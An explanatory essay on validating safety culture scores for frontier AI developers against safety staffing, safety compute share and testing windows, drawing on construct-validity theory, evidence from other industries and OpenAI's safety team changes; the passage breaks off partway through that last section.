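# Safety staffing, safety compute and pre-launch testing time as checks on AI safety culture scores

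## Why a safety culture score has to be checked against other facts

Safety culture is the priority an organisation gives safety relative to its other goals, as shown by its shared assumptions, values and practices. Researchers have long studied it in industries where accidents kill people, such as nuclear power and aviation. It now also comes up in debates about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anyone who wants to compare these companies will eventually want to score their safety culture.

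Producing a safety culture score is much easier than showing that it measures safety culture and not, say, good public relations or a cheerful workforce. Comparing the score with things a good culture ought to produce is a more practical test than waiting to see which companies cause disasters. Three candidates for this comparison are the number of people who work on safety, the share of computing power that safety work receives, and the time a company allows for testing a model before releasing it.

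### Culture, climate and score

The definition above follows the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024), in which an expert committee reviewed how the US aviation regulator assesses its own culture. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Safety Culture* gives a stricter definition, under which safety gets the attention it warrants "as an overriding priority". The committee's definition is more comparative, and the committee notes that companies must make money to survive and that an airline could be 100% safe only by not flying. For AI companies, the comparative definition seems more useful because it treats culture as a matter of degree.

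Culture is hard to observe. The committee relies on the organisational theorist Edgar Schein, who distinguished visible artifacts (who gets rewarded, how people talk to each other), espoused values (mission statements, written policies, public statements) and shared assumptions, which members of an organisation take so much for granted that they have trouble putting them into words. An outsider can quickly read an organisation's mission statement but may never learn its shared assumptions.

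Most researchers therefore measure something nearer the surface. Safety climate is employees' shared perception, at a given time, of the priority their organisation gives safety, and the usual instrument is a questionnaire. A widely used one is NOSACQ-50, which Kines, Lappalainen and colleagues (2011), in *Nordic Safety Climate Questionnaire (NOSACQ-50)*, built from fifty statements in seven groups. NFA (2026), the Danish research centre that distributes it, counts more than 950 studies and 140,000 respondents. Employees mark each statement on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Three of the statements in NFA's *Nordic occupational safety climate questionnaire* (2019) are:

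- "Management places safety before production"
- "We ... break safety rules in order to complete work on time"
- "Management accepts employees here taking risks when the work schedule is tight"

Agreement with either of the last two items indicates a worse safety climate. All three items set safety against output or a deadline, and they would work at an AI company with little change beyond replacing "production" with "launch".

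A culture score is the number or grade that a survey, an interview study or an outside rating assigns to an organisation's safety culture. No public culture score for frontier AI developers is based on a staff survey. The closest equivalent is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The overall grades published in July 2026 ranged from 0.33 (an F) for Mistral to 2.66 (a C+) for Anthropic, out of a maximum of 4.3. The experts graded safety practices, and only a few of the indicators, such as the one on reporting culture and whistleblowing, directly concern culture. But many readers will presumably treat the overall grade as a measure of how seriously a company takes safety, so it needs the same checking as any other culture score.

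### The missing disasters

Factories usually check safety climate scores against injuries. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) reports that earlier meta-analyses had found fewer injuries where the climate favoured safety. Even in factories, this check is imperfect because injuries are rare in any one workplace, so a clean record can mean that the workplace is safe or only that nobody has watched it for long enough. Injuries and climate also influence each other. People who have seen colleagues get hurt think worse of their employer's safety policies, and when Beus and colleagues pooled the studies, injuries predicted a work group's climate better than its climate predicted injuries.

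Frontier AI developers' safety culture scores cannot be checked against their records of catastrophes. There are few such developers, and the Future of Life Institute graded only nine leading companies worldwide. The kind of catastrophe that most worries people, such as humans losing control of an advanced AI system on a large scale, has not happened. Every company therefore has the same record of zero, so differences in their scores cannot correlate with differences in outcomes. Waiting for better data is not a good plan either, because the data would come from catastrophes.

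Smaller incidents are numerous enough to count, but the counts are hard to interpret. The Future of Life Institute added an indicator for major safety incidents in its 2026 edition and describes a growing number of wrongful-death claims against companies including OpenAI and Google. A company with far more users will have more incidents even if it takes the same care. Counts also depend on reporting. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that up to two thirds of workplace injuries go unreported, partly because employees fear discipline. A company whose staff report every fault may therefore look worse than one whose staff keep quiet, so it isn't clear whether a better safety culture score should go with more recorded incidents or fewer.

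### Cronbach and Meehl's alternative

Psychologists faced a version of this problem in the 1950s. Nothing that happens to a person shows conclusively how anxious that person is. A psychiatrist's rating might serve as the standard, but checking that rating would require another standard, which would itself need checking, and so on. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) proposed a solution for measuring a "construct", an attribute that researchers postulate and cannot observe directly.

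Cronbach and Meehl's method starts with a theory of the attribute. A theory of anxiety might include the claims that anxious people sweat more under threat, seem tense to their friends, and think less clearly when in pain. They call such a set of linked, testable statements a nomological network. Some statements may connect one unobservable thing to another, but at least some must lead to things people can observe. Otherwise, the theory makes no predictions and nobody can test the scale.

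The investigator then works out what should follow if a particular questionnaire really does measure anxiety, and tests those predictions. Cronbach and Meehl illustrate this with made-up correlations (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one). Scores on the questionnaire correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That alone proves little, because the questionnaire might measure academic ambition, and ambitious students would sweat too. Further checks show that the scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with the loss of mental efficiency under painful electric shocks, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. They barely correlate with social class, vocational aim or values, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

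The near-zero results matter as much as the high ones. *The Measurement Revolution* (2026), a paper on measurement in economics, restates the 1955 idea in modern terms: the network implies what a measure should correlate with (convergent validity), what it should be distinct from (discriminant validity), and how stable it should be across settings. A correlation can also be too high. Cronbach and Meehl remark that an intelligence-test item correlating 0.95 with age among schoolchildren would be suspect, since it would measure little besides age. By the same reasoning, a culture score that matched safety staffing almost perfectly would add little information beyond the staff count.

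If a prediction fails, the investigator revises either the questionnaire or the theory and tests again. If it succeeds, the investigator may keep using the questionnaire, but this never proves the interpretation correct. Successful predictions of very different kinds support the interpretation more strongly than several similar ones, because a rival explanation that fits them all is harder to find.

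All of this depends on people agreeing about the theory. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one researcher who uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. The same evidence will convince the second that a test works and the first that it doesn't. The word "safety" in AI has the same problem. Someone thinking of chatbots harming users and someone thinking of loss of control will expect a company with a good safety culture to spend its resources on different things.

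The psychometrician Denny Borsboom criticizes this approach. He holds that a measure is valid only if the attribute exists and causes the scores, and he doubts that a web of relations can define many psychological terms. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, sides with Cronbach and Meehl for tests of AI models, because it is hard to say what it would mean for a model to "possess" an attribute like reasoning. The dispute matters less for companies, because managers' priorities quite plausibly exist and cause both what employees notice and how the company spends its money. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains, more practically, that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 advice, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

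### A small network for AI companies

At a frontier AI developer, safety work competes with other work for scarce staff, computing power and time. Where safety has a higher priority, it should get more of each. If a safety culture score is valid, it should therefore rise and fall with three observable quantities: safety staffing, safety compute and pre-launch testing time.

| Predicted correlate | What it counts | Predicted sign | What the company gives up |
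|---|---|---|---|
| Safety headcount | Full-time-equivalent staff whose main work is safety, under a stated definition of safety work | Positive, for companies of similar size | Salaries, and researchers who could build products |
| Safety compute share | Computing power used for safety work, divided by a stated total, over a stated period | Positive | Chips that could train models or serve customers |
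| Testing window | Time between a tester's first access to a model and the model's release | Positive, for models of similar capability | Revenue, and some of the lead over competitors |

Safety culture is supposed to affect both the score and hiring. It would shape the answers employees give to a survey, or the practices that raters see, and it would also shape budgets and launch dates. Safety staffing, safety compute and pre-launch testing time should therefore correlate with one another as well as with the score. An investigator can check the correlations among the three without a culture score.

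The network also needs some facts that the score is expected not to correlate with. A culture score should not simply follow a company's size or wealth, because a rich company can afford more of everything, including safety staff. The score also should not contain the thing it is checked against. One of the Future of Life Institute's indicators is external safety testing before deployment, so a match between its grades and testing windows would be partly built in.

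Older industries have some evidence on whether staffing, resources and time follow safety culture. The idea that they do is at least consistent with how employees form their view of a workplace. Zohar and Luria (2005), in *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, argue that workers infer safety's true priority from how managers typically act when safety conflicts with speed or productivity. If managers repeatedly ignore safety issues, or attend to them only when production allows, workers conclude that the company rewards speed, whatever the official policy.

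### Why spending is better evidence than statements

Outsiders can collect published policies much more easily than budgets, but the policies are weak evidence of a company's safety culture. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study that rated companies' published safety policies, gave one company 75% for having a strong risk culture, citing its framework's mention of embedding risk-aware practices in daily work. A company with a terrible culture could easily write the same sentence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors look beyond the existence of safety policies and check whether the organisation actively searches for hidden faults before they cause incidents.

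Spending on safety is harder to fake than a good safety culture score because the company has to give up money. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has applied the theory of costly signals to AI. These are statements or actions that lose the sender money, reputation or political standing if it fails to follow through. Public promises can qualify, and CSET includes commitments to test AI models under what it calls "tying hands". It separates these from sunk costs, such as large investments in testing facilities, which the sender accepts from the start.

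A safety promise binds a company only if somebody enforces it. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally when their models approach certain danger limits. These four companies also have the highest grades in the institute's index, so backing down cannot have lowered their grades very much. The institute calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Safety staffing and testing time, by contrast, cost the company money whether or not anyone is watching, because it has to pay researchers' salaries and goes without revenue from a new model during each extra month of testing.

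Safety spending can reflect motives other than a concern for safety. A company may hire safety staff to satisfy a regulator or reassure customers, and some safety research also improves the product, so even an indifferent company would have a reason to pay for them. The evidence is strongest where a company has to give up something to do safety work and gets little commercial return.

### When a predicted correlation fails to appear

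Suppose someone surveys the frontier developers, and the companies with high culture scores spend no more time testing their models than the others do. Cronbach and Meehl allow three interpretations of such a result.

A safety culture score may be inaccurate because employees gave the answers they thought management wanted, or because too few of them answered. Only 37% responded to the US aviation regulator's 2023 survey of its safety office, according to the National Academies, compared with 70% or more in surveys at the US nuclear regulator. The National Academies committee also warns that surveys capture only the surface of a culture at one moment, and that large organisations contain several subcultures. A company's score might average the answers of a cautious research division with those of a rushed product division.

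The theory that a stronger safety culture leads to more safety staff and longer testing may also be wrong. A developer that cares a lot about safety might have automated its tests, so that it needs only a week for what takes a rival a month. It might also have made safety part of every engineer's job, so that few people work mainly on safety and the headcount looks small.

The remaining possibility is that the score and the theory are both sound, but someone measured the testing window badly, for example by counting from when testers received an early version of the model at one company and the final version at another. Cronbach and Meehl regard faulty study design as a special case of a wrong theory, but they keep it separate because it has a different remedy, which is to redo the study properly.

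A single failed prediction cannot settle which of these is true because, in their words, "any link in the chain may be wrong". Comparing the culture score with several different correlates helps narrow down the error. If the score agrees with headcount and compute share but not with testing windows, the problem is probably in the testing-window data or the theory about them. If it agrees with none of the three, the score itself is more likely to be wrong, unless the same secrecy has distorted all three measurements.

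An investigator may not explain the failure away and carry on, because one can always find a reason, after the fact, why a careful company would test quickly. Cronbach and Meehl require anyone who changes the score or the theory to test the new version on fresh data. This is hard to do for frontier developers because there is no second set of companies to study, so the fresh data would have to come from later years and later models. Until such evidence exists, Cronbach and Meehl would put the burden of proof on those who defend the score. A regulator or an investor could use the score to help decide where to look more closely, but not as the basis for a final decision.

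## Evidence from other industries that money and time follow safety culture

The prediction that safety staffing, safety compute and testing time rise with a culture score rests on the assumption that organisations' budgets and schedules reflect their priorities. Construction firms, nuclear plants and hospitals have paid for safety for much longer than AI companies, and researchers have compared parts of that effort with culture scores and accident records. Most of this research relates either culture or spending to accidents. Less of it relates spending to culture, the link that these checks on a culture score depend on.

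### Why resources and culture might move together

Managers who care about safety hire people to work on it and accept delays. The National Academies committee draws traits of a good safety culture from the International Atomic Energy Agency, including leaders who support conservative decisions and a deliberate process for scheduling work so that it stays safe. If this is how things work, a good safety culture leads to spending on safety.

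Spending can also shape culture. Zohar and Luria argue that employees infer what managers care about from what happens when safety and speed conflict. That conflict is most visible in budgets and deadlines. An engineer whose manager turns down a request for two more weeks of testing will probably rate management lower in the next survey, whatever the manager privately believes. For checking a score, it hardly matters whether culture or spending drives the other, because the correlation is positive either way. It matters more to a regulator who hopes to improve a company's culture by making it spend more on safety.

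A positive correlation could also come from something else that raises both. Profit could do this, since it pays for safety staff and may also make employees feel better about the whole company, including its safety. The National Academies committee cites the aluminium producer Alcoa, which had both a remarkable safety record and high profits under Paul O'Neill between 1989 and 2000. Safety may have paid for itself at Alcoa, or good management may have improved both safety and profits. Regulation could also raise both, because a strict regulator can make every firm hire safety officers and make every employee familiar with the answers that score well on a safety survey.

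Reactive spending can make a weak safety culture go with higher safety spending, because a company with a weak culture may have an accident or a scandal and then have to spend heavily on safety. Feng and Teo's *Safety Investment and Safety Performance of Building Projects in Singapore* describes a national example. In 2004, the collapse of Singapore's Nicoll Highway and two other major accidents killed 13 people. The government overhauled its workplace safety rules the next year, aiming to cut deaths from 4.9 per 100,000 workers to 2.5 by 2015. The contractors who had neglected safety presumably had to do the most to meet the new rules.

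Some safety spending automatically rises with accidents. Feng and Teo use an older classification that divides prevention costs into three groups. A firm pays fixed costs, such as the salaries of permanent safety staff, before work starts and regardless of its accident rate. Variable costs grow with the number and severity of accidents, because specialists have to investigate each one. Unexpected costs are for measures that nobody foresaw when designing a process or buying a machine. Adding up all three therefore gives a firm credit for investigating its own accidents.

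The timing of safety spending can help show whether it is voluntary or reactive. A firm that cares about safety will already be spending before anything goes wrong, while one that spends only because it has to will increase its spending sharply afterwards. A comparison that uses only one year of data mixes the two kinds of spending, and their opposite links to safety culture may cancel out.

### Building sites in Singapore

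Construction has the most direct evidence on money. Feng and Teo interviewed project managers and safety officers about 21 recent building projects by 11 contractors. They divided each project's total safety spending by its contract value, a ratio like safety compute share. Spending covered safety staff, training, protective equipment, safety committees, incentives and new technology. They also tried to count the time spent on drills, meetings and inspections, which they say firms tend to neglect because it is hard to observe. They measured safety by the working days lost to accidents per million hours worked.

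Projects that spent a larger share on safety tended to lose fewer days, but with only 21 projects, the correlation of −0.34 was not statistically significant. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.67 to 0.11, so the data are compatible with a strong relation or with none.

The relation became clearer when Feng and Teo accounted for how dangerous each project was. Site staff had rated the hazards of work such as demolition, excavation and crane use. More dangerous projects tended to spend more on safety (a correlation of 0.355) and also to lose more days (0.365). Danger therefore made heavy spenders look worse than they were. The standard formula for holding a third quantity constant removes this effect:

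(−0.339 − 0.355 × 0.365) / √((1 − 0.355²) × (1 − 0.365²)) = −0.54

The top line subtracts the part of the correlation that danger alone would produce, and the bottom line rescales the result. The adjusted correlation is significant but warrants some caution, because Feng and Teo tried eight control variables one at a time, including project size and building height, and only danger changed the result much. The 21 projects also came from just 11 firms, so they were not fully independent.

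Earlier studies had found an even weaker relation between spending and safety performance. Feng and Teo cite research on Hong Kong building projects that found a correlation of only 0.25. The Hong Kong researchers guessed that differences in safety culture between companies had weakened the relation. Another study, which followed formal safety programmes from 1980 to 1990, found that safety performance was unrelated to spending or got worse as spending rose. Reactive spending would produce this pattern, but so would programmes that didn't work.

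These figures link resources only to outcomes, but the later Singapore research also examined culture. *Exploring the interactive effects of safety investments, safety culture and project hazard* (Feng, Teo and colleagues, 2014) examined 47 completed building projects and found that safety improved with higher spending, a stronger culture and lower hazard. It also found that culture mediated the effect of voluntary spending, meaning that this spending seemed to reduce accidents by strengthening culture. *The indirect effect of safety investment on safety performance for building projects* (Teo and Feng, 2011) had already found that spending affected safety partly through culture and partly directly.

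Culture can mediate the effect of voluntary spending only if the two are related, so both studies support the positive link that a check on a culture score needs, at least for voluntary spending on building sites. They can't show whether spending improves culture or culture increases spending. Teo and Feng treat spending as the cause and culture as the intermediate step, but the data would look much the same if contractors who already cared about safety chose to spend more.

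The restriction to voluntary spending makes sense because even a contractor with no interest in safety has to pay for what the law requires, so mandatory spending is weak evidence of its priorities. *Developing a Dynamic Supervision Mechanism to Improve Construction Safety Investment Supervision Efficiency*, a study of construction in China, defines mandatory investment as the cost of the minimum measures that laws and regulations require, including safety staff, training and necessary equipment. Voluntary investment is whatever a contractor adds, such as safety committees, incentives and new safety technology. The comparison with AI companies is a little awkward because safety staffing, one of the three predicted correlates for them, counts as mandatory in construction.

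Spending may also do little where culture is weak. *Effect of safety investments on safety performance of building projects* (2013), which also covers 47 projects, found that basic safety spending prevented more accidents where culture was stronger and hazards were greater. Where both culture and hazard were low, it might not have helped at all, possibly because people who feel better protected take more risks (risk compensation). This suggests that a company with a weak culture can spend heavily on safety and still have a bad accident record, but it does not show that companies with stronger cultures spend more.

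*Safety investments and safety climate in construction sites* is the most direct test of whether spending is related to safety climate. Its main finding is that different components of safety spending had different effects on climate. A single total could hide a strong relation for one type of spending among weak relations for others. This is a reason to keep staffing, compute and testing time separate at AI companies instead of adding them into one index.

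### Culture surveys at US nuclear plants

Research on nuclear power has a better sample and more careful measurement, but no data on budgets. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, surveyed staff at 63 sites, or 97% of the operating nuclear plant sites in the United States. They invited 6,333 randomly chosen people in the summer of 2010, and 2,876 gave usable answers, an average of 46 per site. The final questionnaire had 60 statements in nine groups, on topics such as management commitment, willingness to raise concerns and training. Morrow and colleagues averaged the answers at each site and compared the averages with 11 measures of safety performance, for 2010 and again for 2011.

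The table gives the correlations for eight of these measures. A negative correlation means sites with better culture scores had fewer problems, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Measure of performance | Same year (2010) | Next year (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Safety allegations reported to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings with a plant-wide cause | −0.39* | −0.20 |
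| Rate of events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Electricity lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Level of extra oversight by the regulator | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Workplace accident rate | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Across all 11 measures and both years, 21 of the 22 correlations had the expected sign and 13 were significant. The significant correlations ranged from −0.26 to −0.45, so culture accounted for between 7% and about 20% of the variation in those measures. This is a respectable result for a questionnaire given once at each plant, but it is inconsistent across measures. Human error was related to culture in the same year but not clearly in the next, while lost electricity was clearly related to culture only in the next year.

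The workplace accident rate, one of the most common safety measures in research, was not significantly related to the culture score in either year. Morrow and colleagues suggest that such accidents are too rare to be a good measure and less relevant to a plant's culture. The plants' culture scores were more closely related to smaller, more frequent events, which is encouraging for anyone who has to check a score where no catastrophes have occurred.

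Some questions correlated with performance much more strongly than others. The four statements on priorities, such as one saying that nuclear safety takes priority over production goals, come closest to the definition of safety culture as a priority, but their correlations with performance were mostly weaker than those of the full survey. Statements about whether staff promptly identify and report problems had stronger correlations, of −0.41 and −0.48 with allegations in the two years. Statements about personal responsibility were nearly useless because almost everyone strongly agreed with them. Employees at an AI company also know what they are supposed to say about safety and product launches, so asking them what happens when someone reports a problem may be more informative.

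The study links culture to outcomes but contains no figures for safety staff or budgets. Its closest measure of resources is training quality, which had a correlation of −0.46 with unplanned shutdowns in 2010 and 0.80 with the overall culture score. The second correlation is weaker evidence that resources follow culture than it appears, because employees rated the training themselves in the same survey, and their ratings were part of the overall score.

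Safety spending can be a reaction to problems, as oversight of nuclear plants suggests. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places each plant on one of five levels. Plants that perform worse move to higher levels, which bring extra inspections, then meetings with management and eventually possibly an order to shut down. Plants with lower culture scores in 2010 tended to be on a higher level in 2011. Morrow and colleagues think that low scores may reflect growing problems that later require the regulator to step in. Dealing with inspectors and fixing what they find takes staff and money. Someone who treated more hours spent on safety inspections in 2011 as a sign of better culture might well have ranked the plants backwards.

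### Staffing on hospital wards

Hospitals are a good place to look for a link between staffing and culture because they record how many nurses work each shift and survey their staff often. Whether a link appears seems to depend on who supplies the staffing figures.

In *Impact of the Work Environment on Patients' Safety as Perceived by Nurses*, a survey in Poland, nurses who had cared for more patients than usual on their last shift were more likely to give patient safety a low rating (28.1%) than those with the usual number (19.0%). Nurses with fewer patients than usual did not rate safety better than those with the usual number, as 20.9% of them gave a low rating. Nurses who rated safety more highly also had slightly fewer patients each, with a median of 1.71 in the group with the lowest ratings and 1.55 in the group with the highest.

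The relation nearly disappears when the staffing figures come from hospital records. *Exploratory study of staff perceptions of shift safety* compared the views of critical care staff with routine data for 170 shifts. The correlation between perceived safety and hours of care per patient per day was 0.13, which was not significant. Perceived safety had a weak inverse relation (−0.19) with staffing utilisation, a measure of how stretched the staff were. Staff also felt slightly safer on shifts with more organ failures per nurse (0.15), the opposite of what would be expected.

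A tired or unhappy nurse may both remember a heavy workload and rate safety poorly, which would inflate the Polish figures. The critical care study avoids this problem, but shifts on the same unit share managers and habits, so there is little variation in culture to compare with staffing. Both studies link staffing to perceived safety, not to a full culture score. They suggest that the correlation is small when the resource figures come from independent records, which is also how one would want to measure staffing at AI companies.

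A full culture score from a hospital may not solve the problem, because staffing is often part of the score. *The impact of nurse working hours on patient safety culture* (Wu, Fujita and colleagues, 2013) reports that researchers had used the standard instrument, the Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture, in 31 countries. *Ready for change* gives results for the survey's second version, including a dimension called "Staffing and Work Pace", on which midwives gave an average of 3.29 and physicians 2.98. A match between this survey and staff numbers would be partly built in, like the one between the Future of Life Institute's grades and testing windows. Researchers can avoid this by leaving out the staffing questions before they compare the score with staff numbers. Similarly, if a survey asked AI company staff whether they had enough time to test models, researchers would need to drop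 that question before comparing the results with testing windows.

### Deadlines and pressure to finish

Time has received less attention than money. *Time is of the essence*, a study of hospital staff, notes that measures of safety culture have multiplied, while there are few measures of how people experience time at work. In the Polish survey, 32.5% of nurses who had worked past their contracted hours on their most recent shift gave patient safety a low rating, compared with 19.9% of the other nurses. This links time pressure to perceived safety, but with the same weakness as before, because the nurses reported both.

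Drug approval is closer to the situation of an AI company about to release a model. US law sets deadlines for the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of new drugs. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline were more likely than others to run into serious safety problems later, including withdrawal from the market. The study links time only to outcomes, because one agency reviewed all the drugs and the study could not compare safety cultures across organisations. Haste may also not explain the result, since drugs that took until the deadline may have been harder cases from the start.

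Boeing's 737 MAX illustrates how a rushed schedule and a poor safety climate can occur together. In 2020, after two crashes had killed 346 people, a US House committee published its inquiry into the aircraft. It had obtained an internal Boeing survey of employees who did certification work on the aviation regulator's behalf. The survey dates from 2016, when Boeing was hurrying to compete with a new Airbus model. Nearly four in ten respondents reported undue pressure, and their answers describe safety climate fairly directly. But the survey covers one company at one time, with no comparison group, so it doesn't show how often rushed schedules and poor safety climates occur together.

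### What carries over to AI companies

The expected correlation with safety culture scores is still positive for staffing, compute and testing time. Support for this comes mainly from the Singapore studies of voluntary spending, and the nuclear and hospital results don't contradict it.

The likely size of the correlation is harder to judge, because none of the coefficients measures quite the right thing. The correlation between culture and performance at nuclear plants was mostly between 0.2 and 0.45, ignoring the sign. Spending and accidents in Singapore had a correlation of 0.34 before adjustment for danger and 0.54 after it. Staffing records and perceived safety in critical care had correlations below 0.2. A reasonable guess for AI companies is between 0.1 and 0.4. At 0.3, if both quantities are normally distributed, the company with the better culture score would also be the bigger spender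 in about 60% of randomly chosen pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Someone who compares just two companies therefore learns very little from finding that the one with the better score has the smaller safety team.

Several conditions could erase or reverse the correlation between culture and safety spending, and the most important is probably danger. A company with more capable models has more to test and more to worry about, just as a contractor with a deep excavation does. As an invented example, suppose the correlation is 0.4 among companies with equally capable models. Suppose also that capability is correlated with higher spending (0.5) and, because the leading companies are racing each other, with a somewhat worse culture (−0.3). Running the Singapore formula in reverse gives a raw correlation of 0.18, so an investigator who ignored capability could miss more than half of a real relation.

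Companies may also spend on safety because they have to, as with mandatory spending in construction. Where the law or a large customer requires a minimum amount of safety work, an investigator would want to subtract that minimum before using the rest as a check on culture. This is easier for testing time, where a rule might specify a number of days, than for staff who do required and voluntary work in the same week.

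Reactive spending may be an even bigger problem for AI companies than for builders, because AI companies can hire quickly and bad publicity reaches them quickly. A company that doubles its safety team a month after a scandal may be trying to fix a weak culture or only to repair its reputation. A simple comparison of headcounts would still favour the company in either case. An investigator should therefore record the date of each increase as well as its size.

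Morrow and colleagues warn that nobody knows whether their results would hold in other industries. That warning matters here because the 63 nuclear sites did nearly the same work under the same regulator, while AI companies differ in size, products and what they mean by safety. Computing power also has no close equivalent in the older studies. A builder that buys harnesses can still use all its cranes, but an AI company can't train its next model on the chips it gives to safety research. Safety compute share is therefore a bigger sacrifice than most of the spending in Singapore, and so possibly a better sign of culture, though no one has yet tested this.

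## Counting the people who work on safety

The AI industry has no agreed definition of safety work, so two people could honestly count the safety staff at the same company and report shares of its workforce that differ by a factor of nearly twenty. Anyone who wants to compare headcount with a culture score has to choose a definition first, and the choice can change which company ranks higher.

### What to count and what to divide by

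At least five kinds of work could count as safety work. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems, including future ones more capable than people, do what people intend. Evaluators test whether a model can do dangerous things, such as help someone build a biological weapon. Safeguards staff build the filters and monitoring that stop customers from misusing a product. Security staff protect models from theft and keep them inside their test environments. Policy staff write the company's rules and deal with governments.

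A company that didn't care about catastrophes would still want safeguards to keep its customers and security to protect its trade secrets. Alignment research on future systems brings in less money, but it can also help with current products. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, notes that some of the most effective ways of controlling today's language models came from researchers working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a future technology that could do most economically valuable work.

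The number of safety staff depends heavily on the definition used. For example, a hypothetical company might have 3,000 employees, 1,000 of them technical. The technical staff include 40 alignment researchers, 60 evaluators and 150 safeguards staff.

| Who counts as safety staff | Number | Share of all employees | Share of technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers | 40 | 1.3% | 4% |
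| Alignment researchers and evaluators | 100 | 3.3% | 10% |
| Alignment researchers, evaluators and safeguards staff | 250 | 8.3% | 25% |

A critic could truthfully say that 1.3% of the company works on safety, while its press office could truthfully say 25%. The 25% also depends on all the safeguards staff being technical. If 50 of them are moderators who read flagged conversations, they should be left out of both the safety count and the total technical staff, and the share falls to 21% (200 of 950).

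Now suppose a rival of the same size has 80 alignment researchers, 40 evaluators and 60 safeguards staff. The rival is ahead on alignment researchers alone (80 to 40) and on researchers and evaluators together (120 to 100), but behind when safeguards staff are included (180 to 250). With so few frontier developers to compare, one such reversal in ranking could noticeably change the correlation between headcount and a culture score.

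Safety work inside product teams is harder to count. If 200 product engineers each spend a tenth of their time on safety, they do the work of 20 full-time staff, but a count of people who work mainly on safety would include none of them. Adding up the fractions would be fairer in principle, but engineers would have to record their hours, and managers could relabel ordinary bug fixing as safety work. Counting only people who spend most of their time on safety is cruder but harder to inflate.

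The share of staff who work on safety can also change a lot just because total headcount changes. Pasricha reports in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* that in 2023 Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 and OpenAI from 375 to 770. A safety team that stayed at 17 researchers would have fallen from 20% of Anthropic's staff to under 6% that year. Dividing by technical staff instead of all staff solves part of this problem, because hiring salespeople then doesn't lower the share.

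Different kinds of safety work need different denominators. The safeguards workload grows with the number of users, and the evaluators' workload grows with the number of models, but a good alignment method can work for every model a company trains. A very large company might therefore need a smaller share of its staff to work on alignment than a small one, which is a reason to compare companies of similar size.

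### Published counts

The best-known count for a single company comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024. That August, he told Goldman that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left. John Schulman, a co-founder of the company, was among those who had left. Kokotajlo said the departures were uncoordinated and described people as "individually giving up".

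The original 30 would have been about 4% of OpenAI's 770 employees in late 2023, and the remaining 16 about 2%. If the company kept growing, the real share in August 2024 was probably lower. Kokotajlo had left four months earlier, was a public critic of the company and gave round numbers. He also did not say whether the 16 included any new hires, and he left out the people working on the safety of current models. A spokesperson defended OpenAI's safety record to Goldman without offering a different count. The estimate is good evidence that many long-term safety researchers left within months of each other, but much weaker evidence about the size of OpenAI's total safety staff.

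Counts of the whole field vary even more. *Safety Research & Resources* gives about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety in 2025 and about 500 in governance and policy. It also cites an estimate by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that "several thousand" people work on major AI risks, a count that includes researchers at the leading companies and in universities.

The dataset behind the smaller estimate lists 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. The compiler estimated these figures, mainly from organisations' websites, and published no definition of safety work. Staff at two university centres in the dataset have disputed their centres' entries. One thought his centre had about 18 technical safety staff, not the 10 listed. The other thought that perhaps only a quarter of the 25 people listed for his centre worked on the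 governance of very advanced AI. Errors of that size could easily change the order of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so these numbers are too unreliable to correlate with a culture score.

### OpenAI's safety teams since 2024

When a company publishes no headcount, outsiders tend to watch its safety teams instead. This reveals little about how many people work on safety, as OpenAI's repeated reorganisations of its safety teams show.

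| Date | Team | What happened | Where the staff went |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment | Dissolved after both leaders resigned | Other research teams |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness | Closed when its leader resigned | Mostly unspecified |
| February 2026 | Mission Alignment | Disbanded after 16 months | Various teams, unspecified |
| July 2026 | Safety teams generally | Merged with research under one executive | Same work, new reporting line |
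| July 2026 | Preparedness | Reportedly disbanded, which OpenAI denies | Existing teams, by type of risk |

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI later moved the team's remaining members into broader research. It then broke up its AGI Readiness team. Miles Brundage, who led that team, said the new chief economist would take over part of its work, but Fortune (2024) reported that he did not say where the other staff were going.

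OpenAI's Mission Alignment team had seven employees, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. A spokesperson quoted in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* called the disbanding a routine reorganisation and said the staff were doing similar work elsewhere, but couldn't say where. It is also unclear whether these seven people should count as safety staff. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) describes the team as Superalignment's successor, while Platformer says its purpose was to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone.

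The July 2026 merger covered far more people. OpenAI's safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title is vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left.

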